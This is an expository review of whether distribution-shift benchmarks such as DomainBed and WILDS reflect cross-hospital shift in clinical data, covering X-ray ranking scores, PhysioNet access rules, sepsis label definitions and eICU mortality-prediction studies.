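Pretraining can be useful even if it makes a benchmark harder to interpret. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* compared 19 methods using more than 85,000 models and found that pretraining and data augmentation often gave large gains over ERM. But the best method varied between datasets and types of shift, so a method that ranks high on one benchmark may not rank high on another.

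### Predicting performance without data from the new hospital

If benchmarks are an uncertain guide, a hospital might try to estimate from the training data alone which model will travel best. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, propose a score for this purpose. It measures whether a model gives similar predictions for two chest X-rays of the same patient, compared with X-rays of two different patients:

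$$\text{STAMP}=1-\frac{SV}{AV}$$

SV is the average squared distance between the model's predictions for the same patient, and AV is the average for different patients. If SV is 0.05 and AV is 0.25, the score is 0.8. If a model's predictions change with the machine or the patient's position, its SV should be higher and its score lower.

Mahbub and Biswas scored 44 models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and compared the resulting ranking with the models' ranking by AUROC on four other datasets. They made the same comparison using the models' ordinary AUROC on NIH data. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

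| Test data | Rank correlation with STAMP | Rank correlation with NIH AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.855 | 0.861 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.844 | 0.887 |
| RSNA Pneumonia | 0.311 | 0.291 |
| Average | 0.715 | 0.727 |

STAMP ranked the models well on three datasets, but the ordinary test score did slightly better on all three. The differences are small for a comparison of 44 models. STAMP does not need diagnostic labels, but a developer who has trained a diagnostic model normally has them. STAMP may be more useful as a supplement to that score, since it still predicted performance on VinDr-CXR after Mahbub and Biswas controlled for NIH AUROC and model size (a correlation of 0.536).

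These results also suggest that accuracy on the line holds for chest X-rays, but with a weaker correlation than for photos. On the probit scale, NIH AUROC accounts for 62% to 69% of the variation on the first three datasets.

Both rankings did badly on RSNA Pneumonia, which consists of NIH X-rays that experts relabelled for possible pneumonia, so it is not really a new hospital. Mahbub and Biswas attribute the poor results to the dataset having only one diagnosis while their score covers 14, and a version of STAMP for pneumonia alone raised the correlation to 0.663. The new labels may be another reason, because STAMP's theory assumes that the relation between image and label stays the same (no concept shift).

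*ODP-Bench* (2025) used 29 datasets to test ten earlier methods of making such predictions, and found that they worked on artificially corrupted images but not on varied natural shifts. A second method from 2026, Inside-Out, analyses the internal connections of vision transformers, a type of image network. Mahbub and Biswas report an average rank correlation of 0.766 on PACS, Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita. Even a perfect ranking would identify only the best available model, which might still be too inaccurate to use at the new hospital.

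STAMP would also be hard to apply to patient records. It rewards stable predictions for the same patient, but in intensive care a patient's risk can change within hours, and a useful model has to update its prediction.

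## Which data types are covered and why patient records are missing

DomainBed and WILDS together have 17 datasets, and 13 of them consist of images. Neither suite includes tables of patient data or physiological time series, such as hourly heart rates.

| Type of data | DomainBed | WILDS |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 7 | 6 |
| Text | 0 | 2 |
| Computer code | 0 | 1 |
| Molecular graphs | 0 | 1 |
| Patient tables | 0 | 0 |
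| Physiological time series | 0 | 0 |

The datasets added to DomainBed since its release are also image datasets. Besides the two from WILDS, ecosyste.ms lists SVIRO (car interiors) and Spawrious (generated pictures of dogs). Adding another image dataset takes almost no work, because the software can read any folder of pictures sorted by domain and then by class. Patient records don't fit that layout because they mix numbers, codes and text from different times, and the correct prediction can change during a hospital stay.

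Three WILDS datasets come from medicine or biology, but only Camelyon17, the tissue slides, comes from patient care. RxRx1 contains images of laboratory cells treated with small RNA molecules that interfere with particular genes. Its experimental batches differ slightly in conditions such as temperature and humidity. OGB-MolPCBA contains only molecules and their test results. RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA are useful for drug discovery, but neither provides evidence of how a model would perform on patients.

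Camelyon17 and RxRx1 also have balanced labels. Half of the patches in every Camelyon17 split contain tumour, and every RxRx1 training batch has one sample of each treatment. Hospitals differ in the share of their patients who die or develop sepsis, so patient records would also test whether a model can handle such differences, known as label shift.

### The WILDS team's reasons

Koh and colleagues did consider medicine. They cite evidence that hospitals differ in their imaging and laboratory testing, and a 2019 study by Nestor and colleagues in which switching record systems lowered models' performance. They call medical benchmarks a promising direction but describe three difficulties.

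One reason patient records are missing from WILDS is that many health disparities have causes other than distribution shift. Some groups have less access to care or more illnesses to begin with. A model may also predict the wrong outcome. For example, a model that predicts medical costs as a stand-in for illness will underestimate how ill people are when they get little care, and training on more of those people won't help. WILDS accepts a dataset only if the shift itself lowers performance, so such cases don't qualify.

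Several studies have found only small differences in models' performance between demographic groups. Another study found larger differences in the true positive rate, which is the share of actual cases that a model flags. Koh and colleagues point out that these differences might arise because the condition is more common in some groups than in others. In the invented example below, a model gives each patient a risk of 40% or 10%, and these risks are correct in both groups. The ward acts on any risk above 30%.

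| | Patients at 40% | Patients at 10% | Cases flagged | All cases | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Group 2 | 20 | 180 | 8 | 26 | 31% |

The model misses most cases in group 2 even though its probabilities are accurate. Training on more patients from group 2 with the same inputs would not close the gap.

Concept shift is a more serious difficulty. Many medical shifts are of this kind, such as when clinicians adopt a new procedure. Koh and colleagues say that an abrupt change in practice can make it hard to meet their leverage condition, which requires that a model be able to learn from the training data how to handle the shift. If a hospital began to treat a condition differently in 2015 and all the training records are older, those records don't show how patients do under the new treatment. Data from many hospitals could help if some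 of them had made the change earlier.

The last difficulty is that strict privacy laws often prevent hospitals from sharing data. Koh and colleagues note that few health record benchmarks are widely used. The main exception is MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, and even on MIMIC, predictive performance has improved relatively little.

The argument about disparities applies mainly to demographic groups, so it is a weak reason to leave out comparisons between hospitals. Concept shift is a better reason, although DomainBed includes Colored MNIST, which also has concept shift.

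### Access to the records

MIMIC is available through PhysioNet, a platform for medical research data with close ties to MIT. The records are stripped of names and other direct identifiers, but researchers must still take a course in research on human subjects, apply for credentials and sign a data use agreement, according to the MIMIC website. Students and postdocs also name their supervisor as a reference, and approval can take several working days, according to Georgia Tech's *April 16, 2026 BME-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Hackathon*. PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) includes a June notice that staffing changes are likely to cause significant delays.

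WILDS has no such procedure. One command downloads all ten datasets, including the test labels, and the WILDS website links to the trained models' weights.

Under PhysioNet's agreement, users may not share access and may use the data only for scientific research. If they publish results, they must release their code. They may not try to identify any patient or institution. If a model failed at one hospital in a database of many anonymous hospitals, the researcher therefore could not find out which hospital it was and might never learn why.

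PhysioNet also asks researchers, in its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), to treat datasets and models derived from the data as sensitive and to share them only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement. A team that merged MIMIC with other records could not simply put the result on its own website, but it could publish the code that builds the benchmark and let users apply for the data themselves. Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues (2021) did this in *BEDS-Bench*, which combines MIMIC with PICDB, a Chinese database of children in intensive care.

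PhysioNet counts sending records to a hosted language model as sharing them with a third party. *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) still suggested particular services, including Azure OpenAI with human review switched off. The current rules, in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), no longer recommend any service and strongly recommend running models locally. Researchers may use a cloud service only if they verify that it retains no data, does not train on the data and allows no human review. PhysioNet warns that even a promise of zero retention may not be enough, because of internal logging or caching. The notice also repeats that the agreement forbids sending data through an API, which is hard to reconcile with these conditions. Testing a hosted model on MIMIC is therefore much harder than testing it on the product reviews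 in WILDS.

Researchers in some countries can't access certain datasets. In July 2025, PhysioNet blocked some controlled-access datasets for users in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) attributes this to a US Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a similar ban for its data repositories from April 2025 in its *Implementation Update*, and in December it proposed a new policy on controlled-access data (NIH, 2025). If a benchmark combined American and Chinese records, a Chinese hospital that supplied some of them might therefore be unable to access part of the benchmark.

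### Few hospitals, open test labels and hidden dates

MIMIC and PICDB each come from a single hospital. A developer can train on one and test on the other, but methods such as CORAL and IRM compare training domains, so they need at least two hospitals for training and a third for testing. A WILDS-style split would need a fourth for validation. Larger databases exist, notably eICU, which covers many US hospitals, but one comparison of its regions found no drop in performance, which would rule it out for WILDS.

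Patient records also lack a standard public benchmark with a hidden test set, in which an organiser keeps the outcomes secret and scores other people's models. That doesn't explain why DomainBed and WILDS leave out patient records, since they have no hidden test set either. But a hidden test set would matter for a future benchmark, because everyone with access to MIMIC can see the outcomes and could tune a model to them, even unintentionally. To prevent this, somebody would have to hold back records and run the submitted models. PhysioNet already runs a yearly contest in which it scores submitted algorithms; the 2026 task is to predict cognitive impairment from sleep studies.

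De-identification can also hide the calendar year, which would be a natural domain. MIMIC-III, the 2016 version, shifts each patient's dates by a random amount. The intervals within a stay remain correct, but two people who arrived on the same day in 2009 might appear under 2131 and 2178. A developer therefore can't train on earlier years and test on later ones, as FMoW does with satellite images. Nestor and colleagues needed a version of MIMIC-III with the actual years to show that models did worse on later patients. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, gives a three-year range for each patient, which is enough for a rough test.

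### One blood test in two databases

Even with full access to several databases, a developer has to harmonise them, which means mapping their variables, codes, units and time steps to a common form. The table gives an invented example of how two hospitals might record the same patient's creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

| | Database A | Database B |
|---|---|---|
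| Local code | CREAT | 3071 |
| Unit | mg/dL | µmol/L |
| Hour 0 | 1.2 | 106 |
| Hour 6 | 1.5 | – |
| Hour 12 | 1.9 | – |
| Hour 18 | 2.3 | – |
| Hour 24 | 2.6 | 230 |

The values at hour 0 are the same, since 1 mg/dL of creatinine equals 88.4 µmol/L. If nobody converted the units, a model trained on database A would treat 106 as a level far beyond severe kidney failure. Its accuracy on database B could then collapse, and a benchmark would count this as the effect of a new hospital.

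The conversion is easy, but someone first has to establish that CREAT and 3071 are the same test. Standard codes don't fully solve this. LOINC, an international code system for laboratory tests, has one code for creatinine measured by mass and another for creatinine in moles, so a program that matches identical codes would treat them as different tests.

Many entries have no standard code at all. Avati and colleagues kept the parts of MIMIC and PICDB that they could match and left out the rest:

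| Part of the record | MIMIC | PICDB | Harmonised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | ICD-9, an international code system for diseases | Chinese edition of its successor, ICD-10 | Each Chinese code mapped to one or more ICD-9 codes |
| Drugs | US drug codes | Text descriptions | A third code system, with software to extract the codes from the text |
| Laboratory tests | 727 types, 137 with a LOINC code | 822 types, 118 with a LOINC code | Only tests with a LOINC code |
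| Vital signs and other bedside entries | 6,646 types | 19 types | A subset of MIMIC's types, matched to PICDB's |
| Fluids in and out | Volume and type | Volume only | Volume only |

More than four-fifths of laboratory test types in each database had no LOINC code. The share of test results lost is probably smaller, because common tests are more likely to have a code. MIMIC has about two million clinical notes, while PICDB has none.

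Two collections of X-rays take far less work to match. The same few lines of code can give every image the same size in pixels, number of colour channels and bits per pixel, and nobody has to decide what each pixel means. Avati and colleagues describe experiments across image datasets as common and straightforward for this reason. This matches only the format of the images. Traces of the scanner may remain in them, and the two collections may define a diagnosis differently.

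### One patient under two definitions of sepsis

Patient records are also hard to label. No entry reliably shows whether a patient has sepsis, for example, so researchers infer it from other information in the record, and reasonable rules for doing this can produce different labels.

Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which measures how badly six organ systems are failing. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from antibiotics and cultures ordered close together. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed for surveillance, has different criteria. CLIF, a project for a common format for intensive care data, has turned them into working rules. They require a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics starting within two days of it, and a sign of organ failure, such as a doubling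 of creatinine or a lactate level of at least 2.0 mmol/L. (The four-day minimum can be waived if the patient dies or leaves for another hospital or a hospice.)

Suppose two patients each have a blood culture and five days of intravenous antibiotics, with no signs of organ failure except those in the table:

| Finding | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine rises from 1.1 to 2.0 mg/dL | Yes, because SOFA rises by two points | No, because creatinine has not doubled |
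| Lactate is 2.4 mmol/L | No, because SOFA does not include lactate | Yes |

Such disagreements are common. *Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (2021) applied five definitions to 286,759 encounters at one hospital in St. Louis:

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Died in hospital | Time from admission to onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | 4.4% | 24.1% | 4.6 hours |
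| SEP-1 | 4.8% | 22.5% | 7.6 hours |
| Billing codes | 7.2% | 20.4% | – |
| Sepsis-3 | 7.5% | 18.8% | 4.1 hours |
| Sepsis-1 (an older definition) | 11.3% | 13.6% | 2.9 hours |

The Sepsis-3 definition identified 21,550 cases and the Adult Sepsis Event definition identified 12,494, but only 7,763 cases met both. That is 36% of the Sepsis-3 cases and 62% of the Adult Sepsis Event cases. If one hospital in a benchmark used Sepsis-3 and another used the Adult Sepsis Event, sepsis could look 1.7 times as common at the first hospital even if their patients were identical.

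Using one definition everywhere would remove that difference, but others would remain. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* notes that the CDC definition identifies heart and lung failure by the treatment a patient receives. Patients without access to intensive care are therefore less likely to count as having sepsis. A hospital that measures creatinine once a day may also miss a brief peak that more frequent testing would catch. According to *Sepsis in silico*, US hospitals used billing codes for sepsis more and more before 2017, while their use of codes for the underlying infections stayed level or fell, which suggests that awareness and financial incentives had influenced the coding.

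A written definition may also leave choices to programmers. Sepsis-3 doesn't specify when sepsis begins, so some researchers use the time of organ failure, others the time of suspected infection, and others whichever came first. The CDC definition is circular when applied literally. To date the onset, a program must compare creatinine with a baseline, but the choice of baseline depends on whether sepsis began before or after the patient's third day in hospital. CLIF calculates both versions and uses the day of the blood culture to choose between them. Another team could reasonably solve the problem differently and get slightly different labels.

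Benchmark designers can avoid much of this by choosing simpler outcomes, such as death in hospital and length of stay, which Avati and colleagues used. These are easier to extract, but they also depend on local practice, such as how early a hospital moves dying patients to a hospice.

### How much to harmonise

A benchmark needs enough harmonisation to avoid measuring artefacts such as unconverted units, but too much can remove the differences between hospitals that the benchmark is supposed to test.

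The creatinine example shows both risks. If the developer converts the units and fills each gap with the last known value, then at hour 18 the model gets 2.3 from database A and 1.2 from database B for the same patient. It is therefore likely to underestimate her risk at hospital B. If the developer instead keeps one value a day from each database, the two records would match, but they would omit the steady rise at hospital A during the first day. The benchmark would also no longer test how a model performs when it is moved to a hospital that measures creatinine less often.

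The same problem arises with the switch between record systems that Koh and colleagues cite. To fix this, Nestor and colleagues proposed grouping the variables into broader clinical concepts. This is sensible for a hospital that wants its model to keep working, but a benchmark that grouped the variables in advance would hide a failure that an unprepared hospital would experience.

One reasonable approach is to correct whatever a hospital would correct before switching a model on, such as mismatched units and codes. Differences in testing should stay in the data, because no software can recover the result of a blood test that nobody ordered. This doesn't settle every case, because hospitals differ in how much technical work they can afford, and someone still has to choose which variables to drop when the databases don't record the same things.

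### Law, cost and habit

Patient records are missing only partly because of the law. The ban on users in certain countries follows directly from a US government rule. But US health privacy law no longer protects records once they are properly de-identified, so the training course and the agreement are largely conditions that the data's custodians chose. They have good reason to be careful, because a detailed record might still identify the patient. Hiding the year is also partly a choice, since the law's standard list of details to remove includes exact dates but not years.

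The rules make a patient benchmark less convenient but don't prevent one. MIMIC-III was already available when DomainBed and WILDS appeared, and the later suites TableShift and Wild-Time include patient data. Downloading has also become easier, though users still have to wait for approval. In November 2026, PhysioNet released a tool that lets approved users fetch MIMIC-IV with a single command after signing in.

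Researchers' habit of working with images is probably another reason patient records are missing. DomainBed was designed around image networks, and even the medical task Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested for future work uses images. A researcher can quickly test a new training method on another image dataset, but patient records require a different kind of network and some clinical knowledge.

The largest obstacle is probably the work of harmonising the records and defining the labels. This work would be needed even if every hospital published its data, and it requires clinicians as well as programmers. A shared benchmark would at least let one team do most of it for everyone else.

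## Do hospitals differ enough? Tests within the eICU database

Harmonising records takes much less work when one organisation has already collected them from many hospitals in a common format. The eICU Collaborative Research Database comes close to this. It holds records from US hospitals that take part in a Philips programme in which staff monitor intensive care patients remotely. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, report that it covers 200,859 stays in 2014 and 2015, by 139,367 patients in 208 hospitals.

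A DomainBed of patient records would only work if models perform worse at new hospitals. eICU seems an obvious basis for one because it covers so many hospitals, but several teams that looked for this drop in eICU found that performance fell only slightly or not at all.

### The 48-hour mortality task

Most of these teams predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. The most common version of the task uses data from the first 48 hours. It includes patients aged 18 to 89, counts only their first stay in intensive care, and leaves out anyone who died within those 48 hours. This gives about 30,700 patients, of whom 11.5% died.

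The model gets 14 measurements for every hour, including heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, glucose and level of consciousness. It also gets five fixed facts, such as age, weight and the diagnosis at admission. If a measurement is missing for an hour, the program fills in the last known value.

These choices probably make hospitals look more alike. Nearly every intensive care unit measures heart rate and blood pressure often, and filling gaps in the data hides much of the information about when staff chose to test.

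### Pooled models at new hospitals

In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) expected a model to perform considerably worse at hospitals outside its training data. They took the 46 eICU hospitals with at least 500 suitable stays, trained a logistic regression on half of the data, and tested it separately at each hospital in the other half. The inputs were 82 features from about the first day, with no explicit treatment data.

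Cross-validation within the training data gave an AUROC of 0.854. At the new hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. The average was slightly lower than in cross-validation, but the AUROC did not decline consistently.

Calibration varied too. Johnson and colleagues divided the number of deaths at each hospital by the number the model predicted, and got ratios from 0.56 (56 deaths for every 100 predicted) to 1.43.

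They then asked whether a hospital would do better with a model of its own. At hospital 73, the largest in the test half, they set aside 500 patients for testing and trained local models on more and more of the others:

| Model | AUROC at hospital 73 |
|---|---|
| Local, smallest training set | 0.614 |
| Local, 2,400 patients | 0.796 |
| Trained on other hospitals | 0.849 |

Two other hospitals showed a similar pattern. These results are good evidence for pooling data, but they don't show that hospital 73 resembles the others, because a local model can score lower just because it was trained on fewer patients. A more informative comparison would add hospital 73's patients to the pooled training set and check whether the score rises above 0.849.

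### Regions as domains

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, made that kind of comparison with a modified version of DomainBed. They used the 48-hour task and treated US regions as domains:

| Region | Use | Patients | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | Training | 10,985 | 9.4% |
| West | Training | 4,527 | 14.4% |
| Northeast | Training | 2,495 | 13.2% |
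| Not recorded | Validation | 1,846 | 12.7% |
| South | Test | 10,827 | 11.7% |

They chose the South for testing because its demographics looked the most distinct. Their model was a recurrent neural network, which processes the record hour by hour. For each method, they tried ten random combinations of settings, kept the best, and repeated the search five times.

The eight methods were ERM, Group DRO, IRM, CORAL, MLDG and three newer ones, VREx, RVP and IGA. VREx and RVP penalise differences in loss between the training domains, and IGA tries to align the domains' gradients. Zhang and colleagues also trained two reference models with Southern data, one on Southern patients alone and one on patients from all the regions.

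They ran the same comparison on chest X-rays. The training images came from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the validation images from the NIH collection, and the test images from PadChest, the only one of the four collected outside the United States. This table gives AUROCs with settings chosen on the training domains:

| Model | Deaths in the South | Pneumonia in PadChest | Eight X-ray labels in PadChest |
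|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.879 | 0.718 | 0.862 |
| Group DRO | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.856 |
| IRM | 0.870 | 0.711 | 0.857 |
| VREx | 0.873 | 0.719 | 0.846 |
| RVP | 0.866 | 0.727 | 0.847 |
| IGA | 0.873 | 0.639 | 0.794 |
| CORAL | 0.870 | 0.756 | 0.855 |
| MLDG | 0.876 | 0.600 | 0.803 |
| Reference model, test domain only | 0.852 | 0.841 | 0.894 |
| Reference model, all domains | 0.878 | 0.812 | 0.900 |

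On the mortality task, ERM scored 0.879 without training on any Southern patients, while the model trained only on Southern patients scored 0.852. ERM had more data, about 18,000 patients from three regions, so the model trained on all regions is the fairer comparison. That model scored 0.878, which means that adding thousands of Southern patients did not improve the score.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the South is probably not out-of-distribution, so the mortality results can show whether the specialised methods do harm when there is no shift, but not whether they help when there is one. When Zhang and colleagues increased the penalty weight in methods such as IRM and CORAL, performance in the South fell, and the best results came from weights so small that the method was practically ERM.

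The X-rays did show a shift. For pneumonia, ERM scored 0.718 and the model trained on PadChest scored 0.841, a gap of more than 12 points. For eight labels together, the gap was only about three points. CORAL scored 3.8 points higher than ERM on pneumonia, but ERM's standard deviation over the five repeats was 5.3 points, and CORAL did slightly worse than ERM on the eight labels.

Differences in labels may explain as much of the pneumonia gap as differences in images. Pneumonia was about three times as common in MIMIC-CXR (7.4%) as in CheXpert (2.5%). This could be because the patients differed or because the datasets used different rules for labelling X-rays as pneumonia.

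### Artificial shifts

Since the real regions didn't differ enough, Zhang and colleagues altered the eICU data to create larger shifts. In one experiment, the patient-record equivalent of Colored MNIST, they added an invented yes/no feature to every record. The feature matched the outcome for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in the validation domain and 10% in the South.

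ERM relied on the invented feature and its AUROC in the South fell from 0.879 to 0.305, which is worse than guessing. The best specialised method, IGA, reached 0.400. Choosing the settings on the validation domain helped much more than changing the method did. It raised ERM to 0.678 and IRM, the best method under that rule, to 0.733. (The validation domain was deliberately halfway between the training regions and the South, so this rule had a hint about the direction of the shift.)

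A second experiment removed patients so that the link between sex and death differed by region. In the altered Midwest, 80% of men and 5% of women died, compared with 10% of men and 50% of women in the altered South. ERM's AUROC was 0.766 without the patient's sex as an input and 0.652 with it. No other method beat ERM by more than 1.6 points in either case, although a model trained on the altered South scored almost 0.9.

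Real hospitals don't differ in this way. The experiments show that ERM will rely on a shortcut if it is strong enough, and that the specialised methods only partly prevent this. They don't show that any such shortcut exists in eICU.

### A search for unusual hospitals

Regions might simply be the wrong domains, because each one averages over many hospitals. Spathis and Hyland (2022), in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data*, therefore searched for individual hospitals where a model trained elsewhere fails. They used the 48-hour task and the 127 hospitals with at least 50 patients:

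1. Leave out one hospital and train a model on all the others.
2. Measure the model's AUROC on held-back patients from the training hospitals, and on patients from the hospital left out.
3. Subtract the second AUROC from the first.
4. Repeat this for every hospital, rank the hospitals by the difference, and take the worst fifth as candidates.
5. Use the larger candidates for testing and the smaller ones for validation.

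This gave 12 test hospitals and 8 validation hospitals. Spathis and Hyland then checked whether access to data from the test hospitals improved performance there. Because the local model had only 1,525 training patients and ERM had 17,962, they repeated the comparison with about 1,525 patients for every model. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Training data | AUROC, all available patients | AUROC, equal numbers of patients |
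|---|---|---|
| Other hospitals (ERM) | 0.71 (0.63–0.79) | 0.68 (0.60–0.76) |
| All hospitals | 0.72 (0.64–0.79) | 0.69 (0.61–0.77) |
| Test hospitals only | 0.71 (0.64–0.78) | 0.67 (0.59–0.74) |

Access to local data made almost no difference, even at the hospitals that looked the most unusual. A smaller network, with about 34,000 parameters instead of 784,000, scored slightly higher, but local data still gave no advantage. Spathis and Hyland also split patients by age and sex. When tested on young women, a model trained on young women had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on everybody else.

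However, the intervals extend about eight points either way, so the data do not rule out a benefit of several points from local training. Spathis and Hyland call their findings inconclusive for this reason.

### How the ranking can pick out noise

The ranking has a deeper problem, which is that a small hospital can look unusual by luck. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the standard error of an AUROC. With A as the true AUROC, $n_1$ patients who die and $n_0$ who survive, it is

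$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

where $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$. $Q_1$ is the probability that two random patients who die both rank above one random survivor, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one who dies ranks above two survivors.

Take a hospital with 100 patients, 11 deaths and a true AUROC of 0.80. Then $Q_1$ is 0.667, $Q_2$ is 0.711 and $A^2$ is 0.64. The top of the fraction is 0.16 + 10 × 0.027 + 88 × 0.071, or about 6.7, and the bottom is 11 × 89 = 979. The standard error is the square root of 6.7/979, which is 0.083. Larger hospitals give more precise results, but the error shrinks slowly:

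| Patients | Deaths | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 0.083 |
| 181 (average of the 12 test hospitals) | 20 | 0.061 |
| 400 | 44 | 0.041 |
| 1,200 | 132 | 0.024 |

Suppose that each of the 127 hospitals had 100 patients and a true AUROC of 0.80. By chance alone, the worst fifth would average about 0.68, and the very worst would probably score below 0.60. On new patients from the same hospitals, the average would return to 0.80 because of regression to the mean. Some hospitals will therefore always look worse than others, even if none really differ.

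Spathis and Hyland's results partly fit this pattern. Nearly all their candidates had 100 to 400 patients, and none of the few large hospitals stood out. Some small hospitals had AUROCs near or below 0.5, while others had higher AUROCs than the training hospitals. They suggest comparing the ranking with a simulated one in which all hospitals are the same, but leave this for future work.

The chosen hospitals still scored only about 0.71 in the final comparison, while the training hospitals scored between 0.84 and 0.88. This seems to contradict the explanation, but the description of the method suggests that both stages used the same held-back patients. If so, an unlucky set of patients would have lowered every model's scores in both stages, and every model did score lower on these hospitals.

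Leaving out hospitals with few deaths can limit the noise. Meirman, Rokach and colleagues (2026), in *COMBIO*, tested a fixed formula that estimates the risk of death from routine blood tests on eICU patients. They compared only hospitals with at least 100 stays, 25 deaths and 25 survivors. But at a hospital with 25 deaths and a true AUROC of 0.80, the standard error would still be about 0.055.

### Two studies that found gaps

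Singh and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion about eICU. Their data cover 179 hospitals, but they compared only the ten largest individually. They trained a logistic regression on patients from one of these hospitals at a time, using 14 standard features from the first 24 hours, and tested it at the other nine.

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled per domain | 1,631 | 5,000 |
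| Median AUROC in the new domain | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Median change in AUROC | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Middle half of changes | −0.065 to +0.032 | −0.017 to +0.016 |
| Median calibration slope | 0.853 | 0.968 |

A calibration slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, so the model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones.

The median drop between hospitals is small, and the drop between regions is almost zero, which agrees with the result for the South. The drop may be smaller between regions partly because the training sets are larger, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from averaging over several hospitals.

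The wide spread of changes between hospitals is weaker evidence of real differences than it looks, because the quartiles also include variation between random samples of patients. Singh and colleagues measured each drop against a validation set with a tenth of the 1,631 patients, or about 163. If 7% of those patients died, the set would contain about 11 deaths, and the standard error of its AUROC would be about 0.08. Sampling error of that size could by itself produce a spread as wide as the one in the table.

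Models trained at hospital 73 had the largest problem, with a median drop of 0.087 at the other hospitals. Its death rate was much lower than theirs. Yet this is the hospital where Johnson and colleagues found that a model trained elsewhere did well. The two results are compatible. A model may learn less from a hospital with few deaths, and hospital 73's own patients may be easier to rank, which would exaggerate the drop when the model moves elsewhere. (WILDS warns against comparing scores on different test patients for this reason.)

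Singh and colleagues also found that the input distribution differed significantly between every pair of hospitals in eICU. The size of this difference was only weakly related to the drop in performance, so a model doesn't necessarily do worse at a hospital with different patients.

The largest reported gap comes from a different task. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, predicted whether patients would be readmitted, using codes for diagnoses and treatments in place of vital signs. They trained on three regions and tested on the Midwest:

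| Model | AUROC for readmission |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the other regions | 51.3% |
| DANN | 54.3% |
| IRM | 58.3% |
| ManyDG (treats each patient as a domain) | 60.2% |
| UdonCare | 62.1% |
| Reference model trained on the Midwest | 69.3% |

UdonCare, their own method, groups patients by disease instead of using hospitals or regions as training domains. It uses the hierarchy of the ICD-9 codes to decide how broad each group should be. It then estimates which part of a patient's features reflects the group and subtracts that part before making a prediction.

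If the figures are right, eICU regions can differ a great deal. In the Midwest, the ordinary model was barely better than guessing, and the reference model scored 18 points higher. The gap was smaller on a second task, predicting the diagnoses at the next visit. The ordinary model's ten most likely diagnoses included 71% of the correct ones, compared with 79% for the reference model.

The gap may be smaller than it appears. Hu and colleagues state that no model except the reference model had seen the test set. This may only mean that the reference model trained on other Midwestern patients, but if it trained on the test patients themselves, its score is too high, which inflates the gap. This problem doesn't affect IRM and UdonCare, which still beat ordinary training by 7 and 11 points, far more than any specialised method gained on the unaltered mortality task.

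### Held-out hospitals in 2026

Several studies from 2026 use eICU to test models on new data, but not all of them hold out whole hospitals. *DRIFT* (2026) forecasts patients' vital signs and tests on 8,345 stays from 131 hospitals. All 131 also supplied training patients, so the test covers new patients but no new hospitals.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) chooses hospitals by their demographics. It trains a model at one hospital with typical demographics and tests it at three with unusual ones, such as younger or older patients. This avoids the noise problem in Spathis and Hyland's ranking, because the choice of hospitals doesn't depend on how well a model did there. One of the three, hospital 283, is also among the 12 that Spathis and Hyland picked for testing.

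In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) examined whether differences in testing habits worsen a model's predictions at new eICU hospitals. One version used the latest values and trends of each measurement, and another also used the timing and frequency of the measurements. Pike split the data into training and test sets in 20 different ways, never putting the same hospital in both.

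The version with timing and frequency lowered log loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily, by 0.004 at the held-out hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.005). The gain is small, but it suggests that testing habits at different eICU hospitals have enough in common for a model to learn from them. When Pike trained on patients from a single hospital in Boston, the same information gave no clear benefit in eICU.

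The benefit also depended on how often staff took measurements. When Pike randomly deleted three-quarters of the measurements from the test records, the version with timing and frequency performed worse than the other version. Retraining on equally sparse records restored its lead. Holding out hospitals within eICU may therefore miss a failure that would occur at a hospital where staff take measurements much less often.

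Averages over several hospitals can also hide errors at each one. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 106,488 patients from 82 eICU hospitals, holding out about a fifth of the hospitals for each test. Its models predict a set of possible outcomes for each patient, which should include the true outcome for 90% of patients. If the set is right for 84% of patients at one hospital and 96% at another of the same size, the average is 90% even though neither hospital is at that level.

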